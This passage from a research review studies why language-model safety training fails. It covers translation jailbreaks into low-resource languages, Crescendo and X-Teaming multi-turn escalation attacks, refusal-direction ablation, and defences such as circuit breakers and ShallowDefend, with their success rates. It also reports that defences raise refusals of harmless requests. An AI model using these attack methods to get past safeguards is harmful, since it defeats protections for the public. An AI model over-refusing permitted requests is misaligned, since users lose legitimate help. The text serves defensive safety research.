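| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table) worked. An attacker can easily try all four, so this is a reasonable estimate of the risk, but no single language worked on more than 53% of requests. Counted the same way, the attack worked on 22% of requests with four medium-resource languages and 11% with four high-resource ones. GPT-4 rarely refused requests in Hmong, but it often just named the language or translated the request into English.

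Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They found a smaller gap, with GPT-4 giving unsafe replies to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, the rate was 0.6% in English and 14.9% in low-resource languages. The two studies used different requests and different low-resource languages, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Translation quality seems to matter less, since switching to machine translation raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate over the nine languages only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

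### The gap in later models

Later open models have had the same problem, often more severely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.4% and 56.6%. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

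The amount of web text in a language does not always predict the attack success rate. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that attacks from MultiJail succeeded against the newer Qwen3-8B 14.0% of the time in Italian, 19.7% in Javanese and 94.9% in Swahili. Javanese and Swahili are both low-resource, so something else must explain most of the difference between them.

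*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful requests in 23 languages. It also tested harmless requests, because a low refusal rate for harmful requests could simply mean that a model refuses less of everything in that language. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests. One exception was Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba, which refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful.

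Refusal rates can also be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that an untuned base model looked very safe in Hausa because it could not produce fluent Hausa. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study of 12 Indic languages in which requiring an output format increased refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

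There is much less evidence about the strongest commercial models. Most of the recent percentages come from small open models and are not a reliable estimate for the largest systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, still lists translation into low-resource languages as a distinct kind of failure.

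### Ability and safety training

Yong and colleagues classified their result as mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 learned enough Zulu in pretraining to understand and answer a request, but its safety training, which is mostly in English, did not teach it to refuse in Zulu. The attack produced fewer harmful replies in Hmong and Guarani, which GPT-4 understood less well, and this also fits the explanation.

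Safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones, according to a study cited in *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages.

Models are also improving quickly in these languages. The highest Yoruba score for any Claude model in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* table rose from 78.9% in the October 2025 version to 98.5% in the 2026 version. The scores don't measure safety. If safety training has not kept up, models may now be able to give harmful answers in Yoruba that are much more useful. But a model that understands Yoruba almost as well as English may also apply more of its English safety training there.

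Unlike with ciphers, researchers have partly tested whether adding safety data in a language reduces the problem. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of them about unsafe requests. Its average rate of unsafe responses in the nine non-English languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. The main experiment didn't include a model trained only on the English examples, so it's unclear how much the other languages contributed.

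Safety training does not reliably carry over to every language. In the Qwen3-8B study, fine-tuning on multilingual safety data reduced attack success from 14.0% to 6.0% in Italian and from 22.2% to 8.9% in Bengali. But attack success stayed at about 95% in Swahili and rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training with multilingual templates reduced the Apertus model's refusals of harmless requests in Belarusian from 17.3% to 0.9%, even though the training did not include Belarusian. This drop does not show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

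### Refusal directions in 14 languages

If safety training had produced a separate refusal mechanism for each language, changing the English mechanism should have little effect on refusals in other languages. Wang and colleagues tested this with refusal directions, which they computed the same way as persona vectors, but from harmful and harmless requests.

Removing a refusal direction from the activations makes a model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Wang and colleagues extracted the direction from English and removed it while models answered requests in 14 languages, and compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and were nearly parallel across languages.

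This result mainly concerns languages in which the models already refused, so it is weaker evidence against mismatched generalisation than it looks. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Before extracting directions, Wang and colleagues had also discarded harmful requests for which refusal words were less likely than all other words at the start of the reply. The directions therefore describe what happens when a model is inclined to refuse, which it usually isn't in Yoruba.

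Wang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks succeed in other languages because the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly, but this cannot be the whole explanation. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22, which is consistent with their suggestion. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

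Ivanova repeated the experiment with directions taken from low-resource languages. Removing the Belarusian direction from Qwen raised compliance to at least 90% in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, close to its normal rate. A direction from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses apparently has little effect on refusal. Yet adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can refuse in these languages, but requests in them often don't trigger a refusal.

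*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) also used an English refusal direction to restore refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method failed in Arabic on all four models tested. Arabic is a medium-resource language, so a shortage of training text probably isn't the reason.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but does not act on it. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, then measured what share of the English difference it reproduced, using the formula Chowdhury and colleagues had used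 for role play.

This retained share was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama (27%), and was sometimes negative. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful concepts without passing them to their safety mechanisms. They base this partly on the finding that literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced almost identical directions, with similarities of 0.95 or more. This is weak support because both versions express the same requests and both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so the directions would probably be similar whether or not the model recognised the harm.

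Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence that models recognize harmful requests. They built a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by how far its activations pointed along it. They measured how well this score separated harmful from harmless requests using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the models usually failed to refuse. But requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer harmful ones reached the level at which the models normally refuse.

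The two studies are hard to reconcile. Both tested Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative retained shares for literal translations in both languages, meaning that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in every language. The studies used different requests and different directions. Aziz and colleagues' direction has the advantage of being tested for its effect on behaviour, whereas Oppong and colleagues analysed activations rather than replies. Removing Aziz and colleagues' direction almost eliminated refusals in Qwen, and adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages.

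If Aziz and colleagues are right, recognition of harm generalises across languages better than refusal does. That is still mismatched generalisation, but narrower than a complete failure to recognise that the request is harmful. This account doesn't explain every case. Their system adds the direction whenever a classifier flags a request as harmful. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had flagged the request and the system had added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

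### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

A model's Assistant persona, as well as its refusals, may change with the language. To test this, Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. The axis is the direction in activation space from role-play towards the model's normal behaviour. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which another model had translated from English.

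They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate extractions of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the differences between languages.

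Similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (correlation 0.774). So did the length of the axis, which measures how far apart normal behaviour and role-play are (correlation 0.904). On the English axis, the model's normal replies were nearer the role-play end in lower-resource languages (correlation 0.831).

| Language group | Mean similarity to the English axis | Replies that fully played the role | Distance from normal to harmful replies |
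|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.846 | 82.4% | 0.080 |
| Medium-resource | 0.777 | 68.4% | 0.072 |
| Low-resource | 0.577 | 37.9% | 0.057 |

The position of normal replies on the English axis is difficult to interpret because activations also reflect which language the model is writing. Swahili replies might score lower without being any more like role-play. The last column of the table avoids some of this problem by comparing replies within one language. It gives the distance along the English axis between normal replies and the most harmful replies to a persona jailbreak, as a fraction of the activations' typical size. The distance was shorter in low-resource languages, which suggests that a smaller shift is enough to produce a harmful reply. But this comparison uses only two or three languages per group, and the uncertainty ranges for the high- and low-resource groups overlap slightly.

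Activation capping with a limit calibrated on English would leave the average normal reply unchanged in English but alter it in all 30 other languages.

Yoo and colleagues also tested whether the differences affect behaviour. They translated the AIM persona jailbreak into nine languages, combined it with the MultiJail requests and steered the model along different axes. Without steering, 51.1% of replies gave clear help with the harmful request. The strongest reported steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. When steering towards the Assistant, the language's own axis reduced harmful help significantly more than the English axis at only one strength, by 1.8 points.

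These differences are small even compared with the modest effect of steering away. The English axis worked nearly as well as the local one, so most of the effect seems to come from what the axes have in common. If the differences between axes matter, the local axis should help most in languages such as Swahili, but an average over nine languages cannot show whether it does.

The correlations with resource level do not establish a cause, because nobody outside the company knows how much text in each language Qwen's developers used. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as how similar a language's vocabulary is to English. The way the model splits words into tokens explained part of the difference in direction, but a language's share of web text still predicted the difference after accounting for this. The similarity result also held in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.834,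 and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.482. The researchers ran the steering tests only on Qwen, and no native speakers checked the translations.

Chinese does not follow the pattern. It is a high-resource language, but its axis was the longest of all and had a similarity to English of only 0.621. Its normal replies were closer to the English Assistant end than those of any other non-English language. In the AIM test, none of the model's Chinese replies received the highest harmfulness score. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so its training data probably contained a larger share of Chinese than Common Crawl does. *MPO* (2025) found that Chinese was a better reference language than English for safety training an earlier Qwen model. An Assistant can evidently differ a good deal from the English one and still be safe.

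### A persona effect or a persona that generalised badly

Persona shift and mismatched generalisation are compatible explanations. A request in Swahili could change which character answers, to one less inclined to refuse. Mismatched generalisation gives a possible reason for this persona shift, which is that developers trained the Assistant mainly in English and it carried over only partly to Swahili. Yoo and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have learned different Assistants from different amounts and kinds of text.

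The steering tests don't establish that the weaker Assistant causes the language gap, because they all included a persona jailbreak and so don't show why a plain request in Swahili succeeds. The axes may also be short in low-resource languages because the model has trouble expressing any character in those languages, which would bring normal replies and role-play closer together. It fully played the assigned role in only 37.9% of its replies in these languages. Including all the replies gave much the same correlations, but that doesn't rule out a general lack of ability.

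When Deng and colleagues put the English version of AIM in front of requests in each language, the differences between high- and low-resource languages mostly disappeared. We would expect this if AIM and low-resource languages both weaken the Assistant, since the language would have less left to change after AIM's effect. Deng and colleagues offer a simpler interpretation, that the malicious instructions outweigh everything else.

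A change of character should also show in harmless conversations. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude tends to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, more rigorous in Russian and English, and deferential in Arabic. Claude's manner therefore varies with language, but none of these languages is low-resource, and a warmer tone isn't evidence of weaker refusals. A better test would be to steer the model towards the Assistant persona on plain harmful requests in Swahili and Yoruba. If its replies became safe without it also refusing harmless requests, a change of persona would be a plausible cause of the gap.

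### Refusal openings in other languages

The early-token explanation could also cover these failures if safety training made refusal openings likely in English but much less likely in Yoruba. This is plausible but inconsistent with the strong reading, because a request in Yoruba would have no refusal to displace. The failures would come from a gap in safety training.

Yong and colleagues' comparison with other jailbreaks gives this idea only limited support. An English prompt that told GPT-4 how to begin its answer succeeded on 2.5% of the requests, and one that ruled out the usual refusal wording succeeded on 11.9%. Translating the requests into Zulu succeeded on 53.1% without either instruction. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against those prompts, but the result shows that a model can resist direct attempts to change its opening and still fail when someone translates the request.

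*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing deeper safety training. Its method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse even when the model's refusal direction is randomly removed. The training reduced attack success in Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam without additional data in those languages. But it could have made refusal more likely at the start of the reply, stopped harmful replies later, or done both.

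None of these studies compared aligned and base models token by token in a low-resource language, as Qi and colleagues did when they developed the explanation. Wang and colleagues already have a suitable measure for the first token. Their refusal score compares the probability of refusal words in each language with that of all other words:

refusal score = ln(probability of refusal words) − ln(probability of all other words)

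The score is about 2.2 when refusal words have a probability of 0.9 and about −2.2 when they have a probability of 0.1. Wang and colleagues used it to select requests and directions. Averaging it over all the harmful requests in each language would show whether refusal openings are less likely in the languages where models comply more. Starting the reply with a fixed Yoruba refusal phrase, as in the test for many-shot prompts, would then show whether the problem is mostly the missing opening or whether safety training also failed to affect the rest of the reply.

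## Conversations that escalate over several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads a harmful request over a conversation. The attacker might ask about the history of a war, then about the weapons civilians improvised, and finally how people made one of them. Every message is a natural follow-up to the one before. By the end, the model may have given instructions that it would refuse to give if asked outright.

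Each reply also opens normally. The model answers a history question with history, and its final answer begins as another historical account. The attacker doesn't prefill any text, dictate the first words or ask the model to play a character. The opening factor is high at every turn because a helpful answer is the normal response to each message.

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024. The attacker starts with questions that seem harmless, then refers back to the model's replies to move the conversation closer to the content the attacker wants. People can do this by hand, but researchers often automate it, with one language model writing the messages and another judging the replies. If the target model refuses, the software removes that exchange from the conversation and tries a different message, so a finished transcript without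 refusals doesn't prove that the model never refused.

### Crescendo against circuit breakers

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version of the same model with circuit breakers. This defence, which Zou and colleagues developed in 2024, retrains a model so that its activations for harmful content no longer resemble the original model's. The training minimises

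loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Here h is the original model's activations on a harmful request and reply, h′ is the retrained model's activations on the same text, and cos is their cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero when h and h′ are perpendicular. A second part of the training keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged. When a harmful request does trigger the circuit breakers, the model's output becomes incoherent. For example, when asked directly for a blog post promoting self-harm, the defended model produced a string of disconnected words.

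Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unseen single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then tested multi-turn attacks, running 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful requests. Each attack could take up to ten turns and remove up to ten refusals from the conversation. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the model with circuit breakers.

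The 3.8% comes from a different set of requests and attacks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 54.2%. The two Crescendo figures are comparable, and they show that circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate by only about a sixth. The effect varied greatly between requests. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email. These individual figures are rough because they rest on few attempts, and the researchers found that the automatic judges' criteria for success did not always match their own.

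The early-token explanation does not easily account for this result, because circuit breaker training covers activations throughout a harmful reply. If ordinary safety training were weak only because it stops after a few tokens, a defence that covers the whole reply should work about as well in a conversation as it does against a single message.

### Success rates on newer models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, but Crescendo still works on many later models. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo on 21 models with the same 159 harmful requests, judge and limits on the number of attempts. The table shows some of the results.

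| Model | Requests on which Crescendo succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

The figures for commercial models may partly reflect separate filters that the companies run around them, so they describe whole systems.

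*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) reports results for still newer models using X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models plan and revise the conversation together. With a limit of five turns, the attack succeeded on 46.5% of requests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Continuing the failed attacks for five more turns raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.0%, so a multi-turn attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its turn limit.

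*EvalSafetyGap* does not compare published multi-turn success rates, because studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured rate. In Zhang, Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, an attack called Foot-in-the-Door succeeded 71.1% of the time according to its own judge, but 12.0% of the time when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 24.1% to 19.0%.

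Measured success rates also depend on which test conversations are used. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 10,389 multi-turn attacks with 2,665 different harmful goals. On one small DeepSeek model, the set's success rate was 54.0 percentage points higher than that of the next most effective set. The researchers generated attacks in rounds and kept those that worked on a group of test models, so the high rate is partly a result of this selection.

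The early-token explanation might cover multi-turn attacks that succeed through repeated attempts. An attacker who keeps rewording a message until the model complies might be exploiting the same weakness as one who changes the sampling settings and keeps drawing replies. But repeated attempts seem to explain little of Crescendo's success. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared a budget of up to 50 exchanges with a strict one of ten exchanges and three retries per turn. Under the strict budget, Crescendo's success rate fell only from 61.0% to 57.9% on Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 74.2% to 79.3% on GPT-4o. Another attack, ActorBreaker, lost about half its success on Llama 3 8B, so some multi-turn attacks do depend heavily on repeated attempts.

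### The same answer after different amounts of history

To see how the conversation changes the model's internal state, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand against the circuit-breaker model and studied the final answer in each. They trained probes to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. The probes classified each token of a reply from its activations and were right on at least 99.7% of the test tokens. That accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have split the data at random by token, which could have put parts of one reply in both the training and the test data.

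They then had both models process the same final answer after different amounts of conversation. The shortest version contained only the last question and the answer, and each longer version added one earlier exchange, up to the whole conversation. Since the answer was identical in every version, any change in the probes' output had to come from the history.

As the conversation history grew, the probes tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added exchange, except in one of the five conversations, which was about converting a firearm. With the whole conversation included, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless replies. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the direct harmful request, the probes labelled many more tokens of the same answer as harmful.

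In another test, the researchers put the entire conversation history into a single user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's turns. The probe results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This counts against the idea that the model complies because it has committed itself in its earlier replies, since here it had none. The single-message version isn't a practical attack, though, because the attacker would have to write the model's answers.

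In the other test, they hid the content of the model's earlier replies while it processed the final answer. For some conversations, the probes then labelled more of the answer as harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it look harmless. For others, hiding the replies made much less difference, and the user's messages seem to have had most of the effect.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that Crescendo works because no message contains openly harmful context. The model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless requests, and the model keeps answering. By the last turn, it has all the context it needs to produce the harmful content but still represents that content as harmless.

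If they are right, recovery training would not address the problem, because it relies on openly harmful requests. When a model represents its reply as harmless, nothing would trigger the recovery. The study did not test this prediction, but the circuit-breaker result supports it indirectly, because that defence also learned from openly harmful examples and depends on harmful content producing distinctive activations.

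The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from five conversations, one attack and two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that they can't tell how far the probes capture the model's own representation of harm. The probes were trained on single requests, so they might be responding to some other difference between those and a long conversation, most obviously length. A useful control would have been a harmless conversation of the same length, followed by the direct request and the same answer.

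### Signs that the model does register the harm

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From the activations at the last token of the user's message, they calculated directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, then used AUC to measure how well each direction separated new requests.

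Separation was weakest in the early turns and strongest near the end, especially for Crescendo. Removing the conversation history or merging everything into one message generally made it worse. Husieva and Alvarez used a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones as a stand-in for refusal, and the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with it. The researchers conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harm from the model.

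The researchers acknowledge that the improvement over time may have a simple cause, which is that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. The most effective direction also came from comparing attack conversations with ordinary dialogues, so it may partly detect an attacker's way of writing. Directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, as we would expect if each one captured something about its own attack. But they transferred to some extent, so they probably also have something in common.

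Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, before the model replied, while Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the final answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single requests, but Husieva and Alvarez derived their best direction from conversations.

Both could therefore be right. The activations may contain enough information to identify a harmful conversation, but in a form that probes and defences trained on single requests do not detect. The problem would resemble the one in low-resource languages, where recognition of harm seems to generalise better than refusal does. It would still be mismatched generalisation, but "unrecognised harm" would be too simple a description. Husieva and Alvarez's results are only correlations, so we don't know whether the models use the information in these directions. A better test would be to strengthen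 the directions during an attack and see whether the model starts to refuse.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

A conversation does two jobs for an attacker. It gives the model a context in which the final request looks ordinary, and it gives the attacker feedback on which messages work. Wei, Lee and Erichson separated the two by replaying attacks with the earliest messages removed. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. For an attack with j messages that reached a harmfulness score v, they defined

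effective horizon = the smallest k for which the last k messages reach a score of at least v − ε

where ε is a small allowance for a lower score. If the last two messages of a five-message attack reproduce the result, the effective horizon is 2 and its ratio to the original length is 0.4.

Among 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, about half of the messages were enough for the attack to succeed (the average ratio was 0.51). In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. The earlier messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones. But if the last message works on its own, the attacker mainly used the conversation to search for a good single prompt, and accumulated context did not cause the failure.

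This is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe results, in which the first added exchange usually had the largest effect. Often only the most recent part of the context matters. The ratio may be a little low, because a model's replies vary from run to run and a short replay can succeed by luck.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 multi-turn attack methods and reports controlled tests of some of them. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the harmful aim across the turns than on comparable increases in context length or the number of messages. Length alone therefore does not seem to make a conversation more dangerous, which is evidence against treating escalation as another case of the long-context weakness that Kim and colleagues reported for many-shot prompts.

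Successful attacks can also be short. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models in *PSYCHOPASS*, with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, taking 3.3 turns on average. Ozmen and Majumdar then tried to predict from the early turns which attacks would succeed. A safety classifier that judges content did no better than chance. Measurements of how the conversation moved from topic to topic did slightly better, even over the first two turns.

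That second signal is weak. The first version of the predictor had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.991, but mainly because failed attacks always ran to the turn limit. When every conversation in the comparison had six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. All the conversations were also attacks, so the study doesn't show that either method could tell an attack from an ordinary conversation.

### Whether the model leaves its usual character

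The persona account may not explain a Crescendo attack made up of short factual questions, even though a long conversation gives a model plenty of time to drift. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, bounded tasks such as technical explanations kept models near the Assistant persona, and this kind of attack looks much like those tasks.

Some escalation therefore probably needs no persona shift. The model could remain a helpful, knowledgeable assistant throughout and give the harmful answer for that reason. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not measure persona, and factual questions about a weapon may affect a model differently from factual questions about software.

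Researchers could test the inference by recording the model's position on the Assistant Axis during each reply of a successful attack and comparing it with harmless conversations on the same topics. If the position stayed in the normal range through the harmful answer, a shift along that axis could not be the cause. In that case, repeating the attack with activation capping should make little difference. The results would probably vary between attacks. A drift in character is more plausible in X-Teaming, which can assign the simulated user a persona, and in methods that rely on fiction or emotional pressure.

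### A defence at the start of the reply

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) offers the best defense of the early-token explanation. It argues that if the first few tokens of a reply determine the rest, developers can put a safety decision there before an attacker can influence those tokens. On this view, a multi-turn attack succeeds by steering the conversation until the model would naturally begin its reply by complying.

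At every turn, the defended model first writes a short assessment of what the user is really trying to achieve and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply, which it generates with the decision in its context.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to make the right decision. The training conversations include five kinds of multi-turn attack, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations of similar form and length. The developers know in advance which are which, so a simple rule can set the reward:

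reward = 1 if the decision matches the conversation's known type and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise

The model must also write a reply to earn the reward, because otherwise it could earn it by writing only "refuse". Only the last turn earns a reward, because the attack asks for the harmful content there. In a second version, another language model judges the reply itself, and the defended model may also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

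The researchers tested two small models on five sets of multi-turn attacks, including MHJ, a set written by human testers. They also used XSTest to check whether the models refused harmless requests.

| Model and defence | Safe replies, average of five sets | Safe replies, MHJ | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
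| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with the rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with a judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

The gains are large, and general ability barely changed. But the human-written attacks still succeeded between a quarter and two-fifths of the time, and the models refused many more harmless requests. On XSB, a second set of harmless requests, refusals by the rule-trained models rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. *ShallowDefend* describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to accept when both models refuse more than half of these requests.

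The test attacks were also fixed scripts. A real attacker would read the refusal and try something else, as Crescendo does. The paper leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem.

### Where the failure arises and where training can repair it

*ShallowDefend* provides good evidence that the start of the reply is an effective place to repair the failure. The researchers took 104 final turns from attacks outside the training data and wrote the model's decision themselves. When they wrote "refuse", even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. Qi and colleagues had seen much the same when they had base models continue from a refusal.

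That doesn't mean the opening caused the failure. The researchers who wrote "refuse" already knew that the conversation was an attack, so they supplied the judgement that the model had failed to make or act on. The defence lowers the opening factor by making the model review the conversation first, which would prevent the harmful reply whether the model had been about to refuse but didn't, or had never been inclined to refuse.

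Other results in the paper are more informative about the cause. Without any training, the instructions raised Qwen's average from 46.1% to 71.8%. Qwen could apparently detect many of the attacks once it had to consider the user's intentions, which fits Husieva and Alvarez's view that the information is present but unused. Some of the gain may just be caution, since Qwen also refused twice as many harmless requests on XSTest. The instructions helped Llama much less, so it may have missed the harm more often.

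A version of Llama trained to assess the request and then reply, without making a decision in between, did worse on the human-written attacks than the undefended model. If recognising harm were the only difficulty, the assessment should have provided most of the benefit. The model also seems to need a reliable link between its assessment of a conversation and what it does next.

The comparison with other defences suggests that the training data matters. *ShallowDefend* trained several of them on the same conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning, with refusals on the attack turns, raised Llama's average from 59.9% to 75.9%. X-Boundary, which works on activations much as circuit breakers do, raised it to 86.3%. Circuit breakers trained on single requests had done little to stop Crescendo, whereas X-Boundary, trained on conversations, worked fairly well on Llama. Mismatched generalisation predicts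 this difference. However, the two results come from different models and tests, and X-Boundary reached only 64.6% on Qwen.

The defence also does not remove the weakness that the early-token explanation is named after. In another test, the researchers wrote "refuse" as the decision and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens undid most of the protection in the untrained models. Training made Llama considerably more resistant but helped Qwen only a little. Recovery training is designed for this problem, so the two methods could complement each other.

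A check at the start of a reply is also limited to the text the model has received by then. Li and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful aim across separate conversations and combine the answers afterwards. No single conversation contains enough to reveal the aim, so a developer would have to link the conversations to detect the attack.

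## Harmful text that begins after a safe opening

A check at the start of a reply also cannot catch harmful text that appears only later. In some tests, a model's reply opens with an ordinary refusal, harmful text appears partway through, and the model continues from it. As it stands, the early-token explanation does not cover these cases, because the opening refusal is still in place.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by Lyu, Jia and colleagues, extends the early-token explanation to any position in a reply. It starts from autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. For example, a model that has written half a refusal will usually finish refusing. Lyu and colleagues use this tendency to explain both why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens and why a reply can turn harmful at any point.

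### Why later refusal words teach the model little

Suppose developers train a base model to answer a harmful request with "I cannot help with that because someone could get hurt". Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. The base model would rarely have started with "I cannot", so training on those words changes it a good deal. After "I cannot help with", the base model already predicts something like the rest, so training on the later words barely changes it.

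The formal version assumes that for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε. To produce probabilities, the model first computes a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores. Let A be the table that records how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes slightly. Lyu and colleagues prove that at these later positions

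‖A‖² < 2ε

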